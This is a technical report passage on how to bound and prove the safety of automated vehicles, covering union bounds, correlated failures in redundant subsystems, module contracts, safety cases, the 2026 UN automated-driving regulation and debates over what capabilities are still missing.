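Keeping a vehicle within known limits when disturbances have known bounds is the best-understood part of the problem. When the model has only a few state variables, engineers can compute the safe set and prove that the car stays in it. With eight or more, they have filters that work well in tests, but the proofs usually hold only for an idealised solution or with a stated probability.

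The largest remaining gap is between analysing the car alone and analysing it together with the traffic around it. An eight-variable car and five other road users with four variables each make 28 variables, more than twice as many as in the largest system that Givens and colleagues tested. Engineers often avoid this by giving each obstacle its own barrier function, but then the filter may find no command that satisfies them all. If a truck ahead requires the car to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more, and a van close behind would hit the car if the car braked at more than 2, no command can meet both requirements, even though each is reasonable by itself. A guarantee would need an invariant set that covers both vehicles and includes an assumption about how the van's driver will behave.

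Invariance also assumes that the dangers are known from the start. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van can instantly turn a comfortable margin negative, even though none of the car's own commands took it out of its safe set. If perception misses a pedestrian, the filter has no barrier function for that person.

Grip is similarly hard to know in advance. A car can measure it mainly when braking or cornering hard, and only on the road beneath its tyres. Sahin and colleagues measured the friction of their test surface beforehand, but a car on a winter road needs a reliable lower bound for the ice patch 60 metres ahead. Temperature sensors, cameras and reports from other cars can help estimate grip, but the proof requires a bound that the real grip never falls below. On a public road, the only bound certain to hold is so low that the car would have to crawl.

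## Combining partial guarantees into a claim about the whole car

To approve a car, a regulator needs one statement about the whole car, but the evidence comes in pieces, such as a statistical bound for perception, a proof for braking, and a crash estimate from a simulator. Adding the pieces' failure probabilities always gives a valid bound, though usually a weak one. Multiplying them gives a far stronger bound, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

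### Adding up failure probabilities

The union bound states that the chance of at least one bad event is no greater than the sum of the events' probabilities:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

This is true however the events depend on each other, because overlaps between them can only make the sum too large.

Suppose perception, planning, control and the computer hardware each fail at most once in 10 million hours. The car then fails at most once in 2.5 million hours. If every failure killed someone, that would be slightly worse than the average American driver's one death per 3 million hours. For the car to be ten times safer than that driver, each part would have to fail at most once in 120 million hours.

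Bounds on learned components often apply to a single image or planning step. At ten steps a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so the sum for four modules has 144,000 terms. If each term is one in a million, the bound on the probability of failure in that hour is 14 percent. Each term has to be below about 1 in 432 billion for the bound to reach the average driver's rate.

The true risk is usually far lower, because the sum treats every error as a separate crash. If the perception system misses a pedestrian for four seconds, the sum includes 40 failures, one per image. If the car hits only one in 1,000 of the pedestrians it misses, the sum is too high by another factor of 1,000. An assessor can correct for both effects but needs evidence for each correction. The share of errors that end in a crash depends on the planner, the brakes and the pedestrian, so the assessor has to estimate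 it from tests of the whole loop.

Doubts about the bounds add up as well. If each of four bounds holds with 95 percent confidence, the assessor can be only 80 percent confident that all four hold. For 95 percent confidence overall, each bound must hold with 98.75 percent confidence, which raises the number of examples needed in a zero-failure test from 3.0/p to 4.4/p.

### Redundancy and shared causes

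Suppose a car has two complete perception subsystems and brakes when either reports an obstacle. It misses a pedestrian only if both subsystems do. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours.

Now suppose that 1 percent of each subsystem's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The chance of a joint failure in an hour is then about

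0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶

or once in a million hours. The shared causes account for 99 percent of these joint failures. An assessor who knows nothing about shared causes can't claim better than once in 10,000 hours, the rate for a single subsystem, because every failure might be shared.

Mobileye builds its case for driverless cars on this kind of redundancy. One of its subsystems uses only cameras, the other only radar and lidar, and each produces its own picture of the surroundings. Testing them separately takes far less time. Showing that one subsystem fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, whereas showing directly that the pair fails together less than once in 100 million hours takes about 300 million. In its 2017 paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye allowed joint failures to be up to c times as common as independence predicts.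 It argued that radar and cameras have different weaknesses, since bad weather affects cameras and stray metal objects interfere with radar. The saving depends on c being small, but if shared causes account for just 1 percent of failures, c is about 100.

Some shared causes of failure are hard to remove. A van can hide a pedestrian from both cameras and lidar, and both subsystems may depend on the same map, power supply or labelling rules. Processing the sensors' data separately also discards information, since a faint shape in the camera image and a weak radar return might together be convincing evidence of an obstacle. And if the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If each subsystem raises one false alarm per 100 hours, the car may brake unnecessarily once every 50 hours.

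Failures can coincide even without a shared fault. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that it is enough for some situations to be harder than others. Suppose that 1 hour in 1,000 is difficult, that each subsystem fails in 10 percent of the difficult hours, and that neither fails otherwise. Each still fails once in 10,000 hours overall, but both fail once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts. In general,

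P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(q₁, q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two subsystems' failure probabilities in a given situation, p₁ and p₂ are their averages, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the same situations are hard for both. It can also be negative, as Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out in 1989. If one subsystem fails mainly in low sun and the other mainly in tunnels, the pair does better than independence predicts.

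Experiments have mostly found positive covariance. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that neural networks of different designs tend to misclassify the same images. Hanno Gottschalk, Matthias Rottmann and Maida Saltagic examined the argument for driving in 2021 and found that networks with different designs and separate training data still made correlated errors. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. Mobileye's pair may do much better, because digits are very different from traffic and real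 cameras and radars differ more than two views of a digit. Few measurements from commercial cars have been published.

A measurement good enough for certification would take an enormous amount of driving. If the two subsystems are to fail together less than once in 30 million hours, no more than about 1 in 4,300 of either one's failures can be shared. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 13,000 failures of one subsystem, none of them shared. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that is about 130 million hours of driving, compared with 90 million for testing the pair directly. Engineers lack a way to bound joint failures that needs much less driving than the direct test.

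### Contracts between modules

An assume-guarantee contract states what a module does, provided that its inputs meet a condition. If each module's guarantee implies the next module's assumption, engineers can verify the modules separately and combine the results. Perception contracts, which Mitra's group used for lane keeping, are one example. For the car that meets a pedestrian behind a van at 25 miles an hour, the contracts might be:

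| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | At least half of the pedestrian is visible | The pedestrian is on the object list within 0.2 seconds |
| Planner | Every pedestrian is on the list within 0.2 seconds of coming into view | The command for full braking follows within 0.05 seconds |
| Brakes | The road allows 7 metres per second squared | The car brakes that hard within 0.05 seconds of the command |

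Adding up the delays gives 0.3 seconds and a stopping distance of 12 metres, but neither figure is guaranteed, because the planner assumes more than perception guarantees. Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 20 metres ahead, showing only an arm and a shoe, and takes 0.8 seconds to become half visible. Perception can list the pedestrian a full second after they come into view without violating its contract. The car covers 12.1 metres before it brakes, needs another 8.6 to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 7 miles an hour.

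Engineers can find this mismatch on paper by checking whether each guarantee implies the next module's assumption. They can't do that for the road surface, because no module guarantees grip. On wet leaves that allow only 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 20.6 metres to stop even if the pedestrian is on the list at once. Either the car has to monitor such an assumption while driving, or the assessor has to add the probability that the assumption is false to the union bound.

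Contracts in a car also tend to be circular. The perception module's guarantee may hold only if the car is going slowly enough for sharp images, while the planner chooses that speed from perception's output. The reasoning is still sound if each guarantee depends only on what the other modules did in earlier steps. The proof then proceeds by induction, one step at a time from a safe start.

Guarantees are harder to combine when they are probabilistic. A perception module that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 on average may miss 1 in 100 in heavy rain, when the brakes are also least effective. Bensalem and colleagues therefore distinguish between an error rate averaged over all inputs and an error rate for a particular input. The average is enough if perception fails independently of the other components. Otherwise, the rate for the particular input is necessary, and it is much harder to obtain,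 for the same reason that conformal prediction can't guarantee coverage for every individual scene.

### End-to-end driving and the separate checker

End-to-end driving removes the object list that such contracts rely on. If a system still produces one internally, retraining can change how the planner uses it, so a contract that engineers checked for one release may not hold for the next. Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance (safeguards that work while the car drives) as an open problem for these systems.

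The usual remedy is a separate module that checks the proposed path and substitutes a safer one if necessary. Nvidia, for example, announced in January 2026 that its learned driving model would run alongside a conventional driving system, with an evaluator choosing between them. The checker can be much simpler than the planner, because judging one path is easier than finding a good one. The checker can also be a safety filter backed by a mathematical proof.

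But the checker needs accurate data about what is on the road. If it uses the learned model's own object list, it approves a path through any pedestrian the model has missed. So it needs its own perception system, which brings back every difficulty in bounding perception errors. Its task is easier in one respect, because it only has to detect whether something solid is within the stopping distance, without identifying it as a pedestrian. Lidar can often do that without learned categories.

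Suppose the learned planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses 1 dangerous path in 1,000. A dangerous path then gets through once in 10 million hours. But if the planner fails mainly in scenes that are also hard for the checker, and the checker misses 1 in 10 of those paths, one gets through every 100,000 hours. The checker's miss rate therefore has to be measured in situations where this planner fails. Finding 3,000 of them, enough to show a rate of 1 in 1,000, would take 30 million hours of driving. Simulation can supply more, but only of the kinds the simulator includes.

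Mobileye described a three-part version in 2024. A primary system proposes an action, a guardian checks it, and a fallback system acts if the guardian rejects the proposal. The car does the wrong thing only if at least two of the three are wrong. If only the guardian is wrong, the car carries out either the primary's action or the fallback's, and both are acceptable. This design also makes needless rejections less harmful, but the chance of a wrong action again depends on how often two parts fail together.

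Another option is a monitor that checks a network's inputs. Bensalem and colleagues propose grouping the network's internal values for known examples into boxes, and accepting a new input only if its values fall into a box where the network's answers were right. They can bound the error rate within each box and the share of future inputs that fall into a box. The second bound matters because a monitor could be safe simply by rejecting every input. They leave the derivation of a combined guarantee to future work.

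A collision checker is worth having because people are least forgiving when a car hits a visible object. But it would not stop a car from passing a loading school bus or entering a closed lane if the path were clear.

### Safety cases

Since no calculation covers the whole car, developers set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In its *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), the engineering company HORIBA MIRA says a safety case for an automated vehicle should contain a description of the vehicle and its operation, an analysis of the risks, test results and evidence of sound safety management. The safety case must also explain why all of this together is enough.

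In the parked van example, the main claim could be that the car, driving in daylight at up to 25 miles an hour, avoids pedestrians who step out at least 12 metres ahead. Held-out tests would support the claim about perception, a proof would support the claim about planning, and track measurements would support the claim about braking. Engineers would still have to judge whether the test pedestrians resemble real ones and whether the list of hazards is complete. A safety case records these judgements so that other people can challenge them.

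Two standards shape most of these arguments. ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction because a component isn't good enough or its specification is incomplete, as when a network mistakes an arm for part of a van. It divides driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers are expected to make the known hazards safe and search for unknown ones.

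Engineers can partly measure the size of the unknown part. The Good–Turing estimate, a method from wartime codebreaking, divides the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once by the number of observations. If 50 kinds of event have each occurred once in a million miles, the car should encounter a new kind about every 20,000 miles. The estimate doesn't show how many of the new kinds will be dangerous, and it depends on how finely engineers sort events into kinds.

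UL 4600, a standard for safety cases that Koopman helped write, first appeared in 2020. It lists topics that a safety case must address and requires the developer to monitor whether its claims remain true on the road, but it doesn't set a crash rate or prescribe any tests. If a company claims that its cars fail to detect fewer than one pedestrian in a million, and its records show a higher rate, the claim is false even if nobody was hurt. In the school-bus failures, a count of illegal passes would have provided this kind of check.

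The British group MISRA, known for its software guidelines, has followed the same path. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) explains that MISRA's first guidelines covered only the argument that ISO 26262 requires, and that the group has since been working out what Levels 4 and 5 need. Bensalem and colleagues object that existing standards offer high-level principles and leave developers to find the concrete methods. The objection is fair, but most of those methods don't exist yet.

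Waymo published its approach to building a safety case in 2023, in a paper by Francesca Favarò and colleagues. The goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo looks for hazards in three layers: the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, its behaviour in traffic, and its operation as a service. Reviewers assess whether the argument and its supporting evidence are credible. Waymo updates the case as it learns from driving, so it can compare predictions made before a release with what happens afterwards. The method is sensible, but Waymo hasn't published the complete case, so outsiders can't check whether a particular release met the method's requirements.

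### What the new rules require

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted for the first global requirements for automated driving systems, which centre on safety cases. It adopted the same technical content under two treaties, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares. Under the 1958 treaty, whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea, a regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 treaty, which includes the United States, China and Canada, the rules are a template that each country can choose to turn into law.

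The binding version, Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the treaty's members have six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027. It would be blocked only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, objected. That is unlikely after the unanimous vote reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the expected entry into force roughly a month away, but the six-month period rules that out for this version.

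A manufacturer will have to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech, it must do so with a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, and with a safety management system that authorities can audit. Simulation, track tests and road tests all count as evidence. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report significant safety events. Each car also needs a recorder for safety data, according to UN News.

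The rules don't set a crash rate that a car must meet. Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore choose targets that differ by a factor of two or more and both satisfy the rule. This flexibility is hard to avoid given how little anyone can prove, but it leaves approval authorities to judge long technical arguments written by companies that know far more about their cars than the authorities do.

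A June proposal to amend the 1998 version, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulator they use, which would at least put the gap between simulator and road in writing. Who or what counts as a road user is still unsettled. When an expert proposed including animals, others questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects.

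In a later update, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported a common view among governments and companies that Regulation No. 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems. It proposed more work on explaining these systems' decisions and finding the root causes of failures. The expert group has both end-to-end systems and safety-case provisions on its agenda for December 2026, and final drafts of further amendments are due by January 2029.

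The template changes nothing in the United States by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and may decline if it gives a reason. As of May, according to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force, so the country's largest driverless fleet operates without a federal requirement for a safety case.

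### Putting a number on confidence

An authority that reads a safety case has to decide how far to believe it. The simplest calculation uses the union bound, which adds up the doubts about the individual claims. If a case rests on 20 claims and the authority has a 1 percent doubt about each, the total doubt is at most 20 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent requires a doubt of no more than 0.25 percent about each claim, which is very little for a judgement such as "the list of hazards is complete".

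Even a small doubt about a safety argument can matter more than the failure rate it supports. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues analysed this problem in 2011. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that a car fails less than once in 10 million hours. If the argument is wrong, the car could in the worst case fail at once, so the assessor can only say that the chance of failure in the next hour is at most about 1 percent.

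Evidence from the road can limit the damage. If the record shows for certain that the car fails no more than once in a million hours, then the chance of failure in the next hour is at most

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

which is close to the original claim. A modest but solid record can thus support an ambitious argument that might be wrong. A new software release, though, has no such record of its own.

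More elaborate methods assign a degree of belief to each claim in the argument and combine these into a degree of belief in the conclusion, often with Bayesian networks. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined a dozen such proposals and found that they could give implausible results, such as high confidence despite a serious gap in the evidence. The inputs are also usually opinions, and precise calculation doesn't make them more accurate.

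Leveson's more basic objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review of the accident found that the people who wrote the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A confidence score would not have revealed a hazard missing from the argument. Bloomfield and John Rushby therefore ask reviewers to search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to resolve each one before assigning any probability.

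## Which missing capabilities specialists name, and whether mathematics is the obstacle

Reviewers looking for reasons to doubt a safety case can start with the lists of unsolved problems that researchers publish. These lists are also relevant to a dispute about what is holding driverless cars back. Some researchers blame missing mathematics, while others blame vague requirements, too little data or careless engineering. There is also an argument that a good enough crash record makes proofs unnecessary.

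### What six lists name

The count below covers six lists of missing capabilities published since 2021. The longest is in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on an April 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. The participants included academics and engineers from Waymo, Nvidia and Bosch. Another list is in *Mathematical Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a white paper from a research programme at IPAM, an American mathematics institute. The other four are in surveys of formal methods (Fremont and colleagues), end-to-end driving (Guan and colleagues), learning-based control (Schoellig and colleagues) and proofs from data (Samari and colleagues).

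A capability counts if the source calls it a challenge, an open problem or a direction for research, but not if the source only describes existing work or considers the goal out of reach. For IPAM, the count uses the white paper's published summary and *Individual Vehicle Autonomy*, a workshop announcement from the same programme. For Samari and colleagues, it uses their conclusions and their proposals for research on systems with random disturbances.

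| Missing capability | Troubitsyna and colleagues | Fremont and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Schoellig and colleagues | Samari and colleagues | IPAM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining evidence about parts into a claim about the whole | yes | yes | | | yes | yes | 4 |
| Guarantees that scale to large, complex systems | | yes | yes | yes | yes | | 4 |
| Models and simulators that match reality | yes | yes | yes | | | yes | 4 |
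| Covering rare or unforeseen situations | yes | yes | yes | | | yes | 4 |
| Monitoring the system in use, with a safe fallback | yes | yes | yes | | | | 3 |
| Reliable estimates of uncertainty | yes | | yes | yes | | | 3 |
| Explaining the system's decisions | yes | | yes | | | yes | 3 |
| Metrics and benchmarks that reflect real safety | yes | | yes | yes | | | 3 |
| Precise requirements for learned components | yes | yes | | | | | 2 |
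| Keeping guarantees valid as the system changes | yes | | | yes | | | 2 |
| Allowing for how people behave around the car | | yes | | | | yes | 2 |

No capability is on all six lists, and four are tied at the top. The count was made for this report from a small, selected sample, and judging one item differently would break the tie. The sample is also weighted towards formal methods and control theory, where researchers often write such lists. Companies that run driverless fleets seldom publish theirs. Human behaviour scores low partly because of this selection, since surveys of control methods mostly cover how a machine copes with disturbances, and pedestrians are only one application.

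The Dagstuhl report has no mark for scaling because its participants agreed that formal modelling of neural networks is unlikely to become feasible. They prefer to verify the monitors and planners around a network, and report successful experiments with planners. They also warn that surrounding a network with conventional safeguards loses much of the benefit of its ability to generalise.

Two of the top four missing capabilities, combining evidence and scaling up guarantees, need new theorems or faster algorithms. The other two, a better simulator and a fuller list of rare events, depend mainly on observing real traffic.

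### The case for new mathematics

Matthew Dwyer and Sebastian Elbaum, computer scientists at the University of Virginia, work in a laboratory that develops ways to check learned software. According to a 2021 university article about their work, proving such software correct "will require a whole new set of mathematical frameworks". Dwyer gives the example of a car that should turn sharply only when an obstacle is ahead. Engineers used to write that rule into the program and could then check that the program obeyed it. A network trained only on examples of sharp turns around obstacles may have learned a different rule. Elbaum says that self-driving cars' abilities have grown much faster than the techniques for ensuring their safety.

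Majid Zamani, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who co-wrote the Samari survey, makes a similar case in the university's *Toward safer self-driving cars*. He objects that carmakers respond to each new kind of incident by adding code, so some vehicles now contain more than 100 million lines. His group uses the physics of motion instead. It has focused on lane changes, and he says it has proved its software formally correct. The next step is to run the software on a small onboard computer connected to a realistic driving simulator.

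This view explains well why testing never seems to end. Each repair covers the situation somebody noticed, and without a general argument nobody knows how many others remain. *Autonomous Vehicles*, IPAM's announcement of a 2019 workshop, also listed mathematical foundations among the critical gaps.

But such a proof has to assume a lot. In Zamani's own example, engineers can calculate how long a car takes to stop "once it detects an obstacle", but nobody can guarantee that it will detect one. Physics also limits where a cyclist can be in two seconds but doesn't determine whether she will turn. Zamani acknowledges that a busy intersection has too many interacting variables for today's methods to handle easily, and his group is exploring neural networks to speed up the calculation. Those networks would need verifying too, unless a separate check covers their output.

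New frameworks can't remove the need for assumptions either. Samari and colleagues find the same trade-off in nearly all methods that derive proofs from data. Random sampling works for many systems, but its guarantees allow violations in a small part of the state space. Bounding how fast a system can change gives stronger guarantees but often takes exponentially more data. Methods that exploit a known structure can need very little data, but they work only for systems with that structure.

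Realistic trials of the lane-change software would be a fair test of this position. If the software has collisions, and nearly all of them happen because a vehicle went undetected or a driver behaved in a way the model doesn't cover, Zamani should conclude that better proofs about motion are not the most urgent need. If a proof holds up in those trials and can then be extended to a crowded intersection with a practical amount of computing, sceptics should change their minds.

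### The case for relying on the safety record

Waymo comes closest to holding that a measured record is enough, though it also tests each release and has published a method for building safety cases. Its best evidence is its injury record on surface streets, which is far better than that of human drivers, even though nobody has a proof for the whole car. Medicine offers a good precedent for this reasoning, since regulators approve drugs on trial results, sometimes before anyone fully understands how the drugs work. Unlike a drug, however, a driverless car changes after approval when it gets new software.

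The record shows whether the service has reduced injuries so far, and a proof that depends on doubtful assumptions about traffic can't show that any better. The record is less useful for judging particular dangers. Koopman (2024) argues that statistics are irrelevant when a robotaxi has driven negligently, because a human driver with a clean record is still at fault for running a red light. He also warns against shifting risk from one group to another. For example, replacing human drivers with driverless cars could halve a city's traffic deaths from 100 to 50 a year by cutting deaths among vehicle occupants from 80 to 20, even as pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30.

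A company can also build up a record in a misleading way. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a practice called bootstrapping. The company drives a certain distance without a crash while a safety driver is on board, uses that distance to justify removing the driver, and then extrapolates from the combined mileage. If a crash happens, the company may argue that it was a freak event or that the next software version has fixed the cause.

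Suppose a car has three crashes in a million miles. With 95 percent confidence, its true crash rate is below 7.75 per million miles. If the company discards all three crashes as "fixed", that limit falls to 3.0, although the car hasn't driven any further. The fixes may be real, but each needs its own evidence. The seminar's participants suggest starting a Bayesian calculation from the claims of a strong safety case, so that the driving record is important but not the only evidence.

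There would be strong reason to abandon this position if a release passed all of Waymo's checks and then had several times as many injury crashes as the previous release. Critics should concede part of their case if Waymo publishes a predicted crash rate before each release and the predictions are consistently accurate, including in new cities.

### The case for more data and larger models

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Many developers of end-to-end driving share the idea that enough examples will eventually cover rare situations. The best public evidence comes from Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, who trained prediction and planning models on 500,000 hours of driving. They reported in 2025 that the models' errors fell smoothly, following a power law, as training compute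 increased. Larger models also did better in closed-loop simulation.

This explains why learned systems have improved at tasks that defeated hand-written rules. It doesn't yet show that dangerous errors will become rare enough, because that depends on how quickly those errors fall as computing power grows. If each tenfold increase in computing halves them, reducing them by a factor of 1,000 takes about ten such increases, or 10 billion times as much computing. If each increase instead reduces them tenfold, 1,000 times as much is enough. Nobody has published a measurement of this rate for fatal errors.

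Even Musk's 10 billion miles would contain few of the worst events. At the American death rate, human drivers would cause about 110 deaths over that distance, spread across many kinds of crash. Near misses are much more common and can also be used to train a model, but somebody has to find them in the data. Guan and colleagues want researchers to publish how performance declines in unusual conditions as well as average scores. They also cite work showing that a model can do well on recorded drives by relying heavily on the car's own speed and motion rather than on its camera images. More recordings of the same kind may reinforce that shortcut.

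The choice of training data can matter more than the amount. Fremont and colleagues tested a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway and found that it did badly at certain times of day. They retrained it on a new data set of the same size that covered those times better, which removed the fault and improved overall performance. The result supports learning from data, but the improvement came from searching systematically for failures.

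Larger models also take longer to run unless engineers compress them or add faster hardware. At 25 miles an hour, an extra 0.2 seconds of computing adds 2.2 metres to the stopping distance. Even if a larger model made a car safe enough, showing on the road that it was safe would take as many failure-free miles as with a smaller model.

Developers who hold this view should reconsider if a tenfold increase in data barely changed how often their cars entered closed lanes or passed stopped school buses. Their view would have strong support if the rate of such errors fell as predicted, over several releases and in places without training data.

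### The case for requirements and engineering discipline

Koopman puts much of the blame on missing requirements, because engineers can't test whether a network does what it should until they have defined what it should do. In a 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Missy Cummings argued that self-driving software replaces human errors in driving with human errors in coding, and that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.

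Some failures fit this account closely. In April 2022 a self-driving truck from the American company TuSimple swerved into a concrete barrier in Arizona after carrying out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. Deleting old commands is ordinary software engineering. Koopman's best example is the Cruise crash of October 2023, in which the car moved with a pedestrian trapped beneath it. He points out that the car had earlier accelerated towards her in a crosswalk, when it was easy to foresee that another vehicle might hit her. A careful human driver would have avoided both mistakes, and preventing them doesn't require a new theorem.

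However, a written rule to stay stopped when someone is under the car would not have been enough, because Cruise's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and might never have applied the rule.

The Dagstuhl report, which Koopman helped to edit, raises the deeper objection that engineers have no tested theory of how learned models fail. They know what to check in conventional hardware and software because they have fault models, which are tested accounts of how components go wrong. Without an equivalent for learned models, it isn't clear what a more disciplined process should control. The participants conclude that for now learned models belong only in functions whose failure people would accept. They want experience from low-risk uses to help develop the missing theory, which would make it partly experimental.

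They also reject measuring a network's safety in isolation, and recommend tying each performance measure to a specific requirement. This is useful, but deriving the right error limits from a vehicle-level target is an unsolved and partly mathematical problem.

A company could test Koopman and Cummings's position by writing precise requirements for known hazards, letting outsiders audit its process and tracking every violation. If its cars still kept making the same errors, Koopman and Cummings would have reason to look for a more basic obstacle. If such failures largely stopped there but continued at other companies, that would be good evidence for their position.

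### What better proofs would have prevented

Waymo's failures in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of these positions. Suppose its engineers had a perfect verifier that could instantly check any precisely stated property of any network. It would probably have caught the fault in the August 2025 release that made cars drive on past stopped school buses, because the rule against doing so is easy to state in terms of the planner's inputs, and the planner broke it. But someone would have had to think of checking that rule, and a good set of simulated tests might also have found the fault.

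The verifier would not have helped in Austin in January, because a remote agent made the mistake. It also could not have checked whether the software recognised every ramp closure sign in Phoenix, because nobody has a formula that describes all images of such signs. The flooded road case is harder to judge because the reason the car kept going is not public, but a requirement about deep water might have prevented the failure.

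On this evidence, missing mathematics was not the main cause of the failures that have made news. Clearer requirements, better checks of each release and more reliable remote assistance would have addressed much of the danger. Careful engineering can lower a car's failure rate, but a developer who wants to show before release that the rate is extremely low also needs a method for bounding it. That method has to combine new mathematics with assumptions that can be checked on real roads.

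### Cost, liability and other obstacles

Even a proof for the whole car would not be enough to put driverless cars into general use. Zamani says that Waymo's cars carry sensors worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, his own figure and possibly too high, and sometimes need remote staff when they get stuck. Both expenses affect whether a service can make money. Troubitsyna and colleagues observe that companies may put limiting their liability ahead of maximising safety, for example by complying with a standard instead of improving a design. Security also conflicts with safety assessment, because engineers must install updates quickly to stop new attacks, while safety assessors prefer to change as little as possible. IPAM adds the effects on traffic flow, land use and city design, which would matter even if the cars never crashed.
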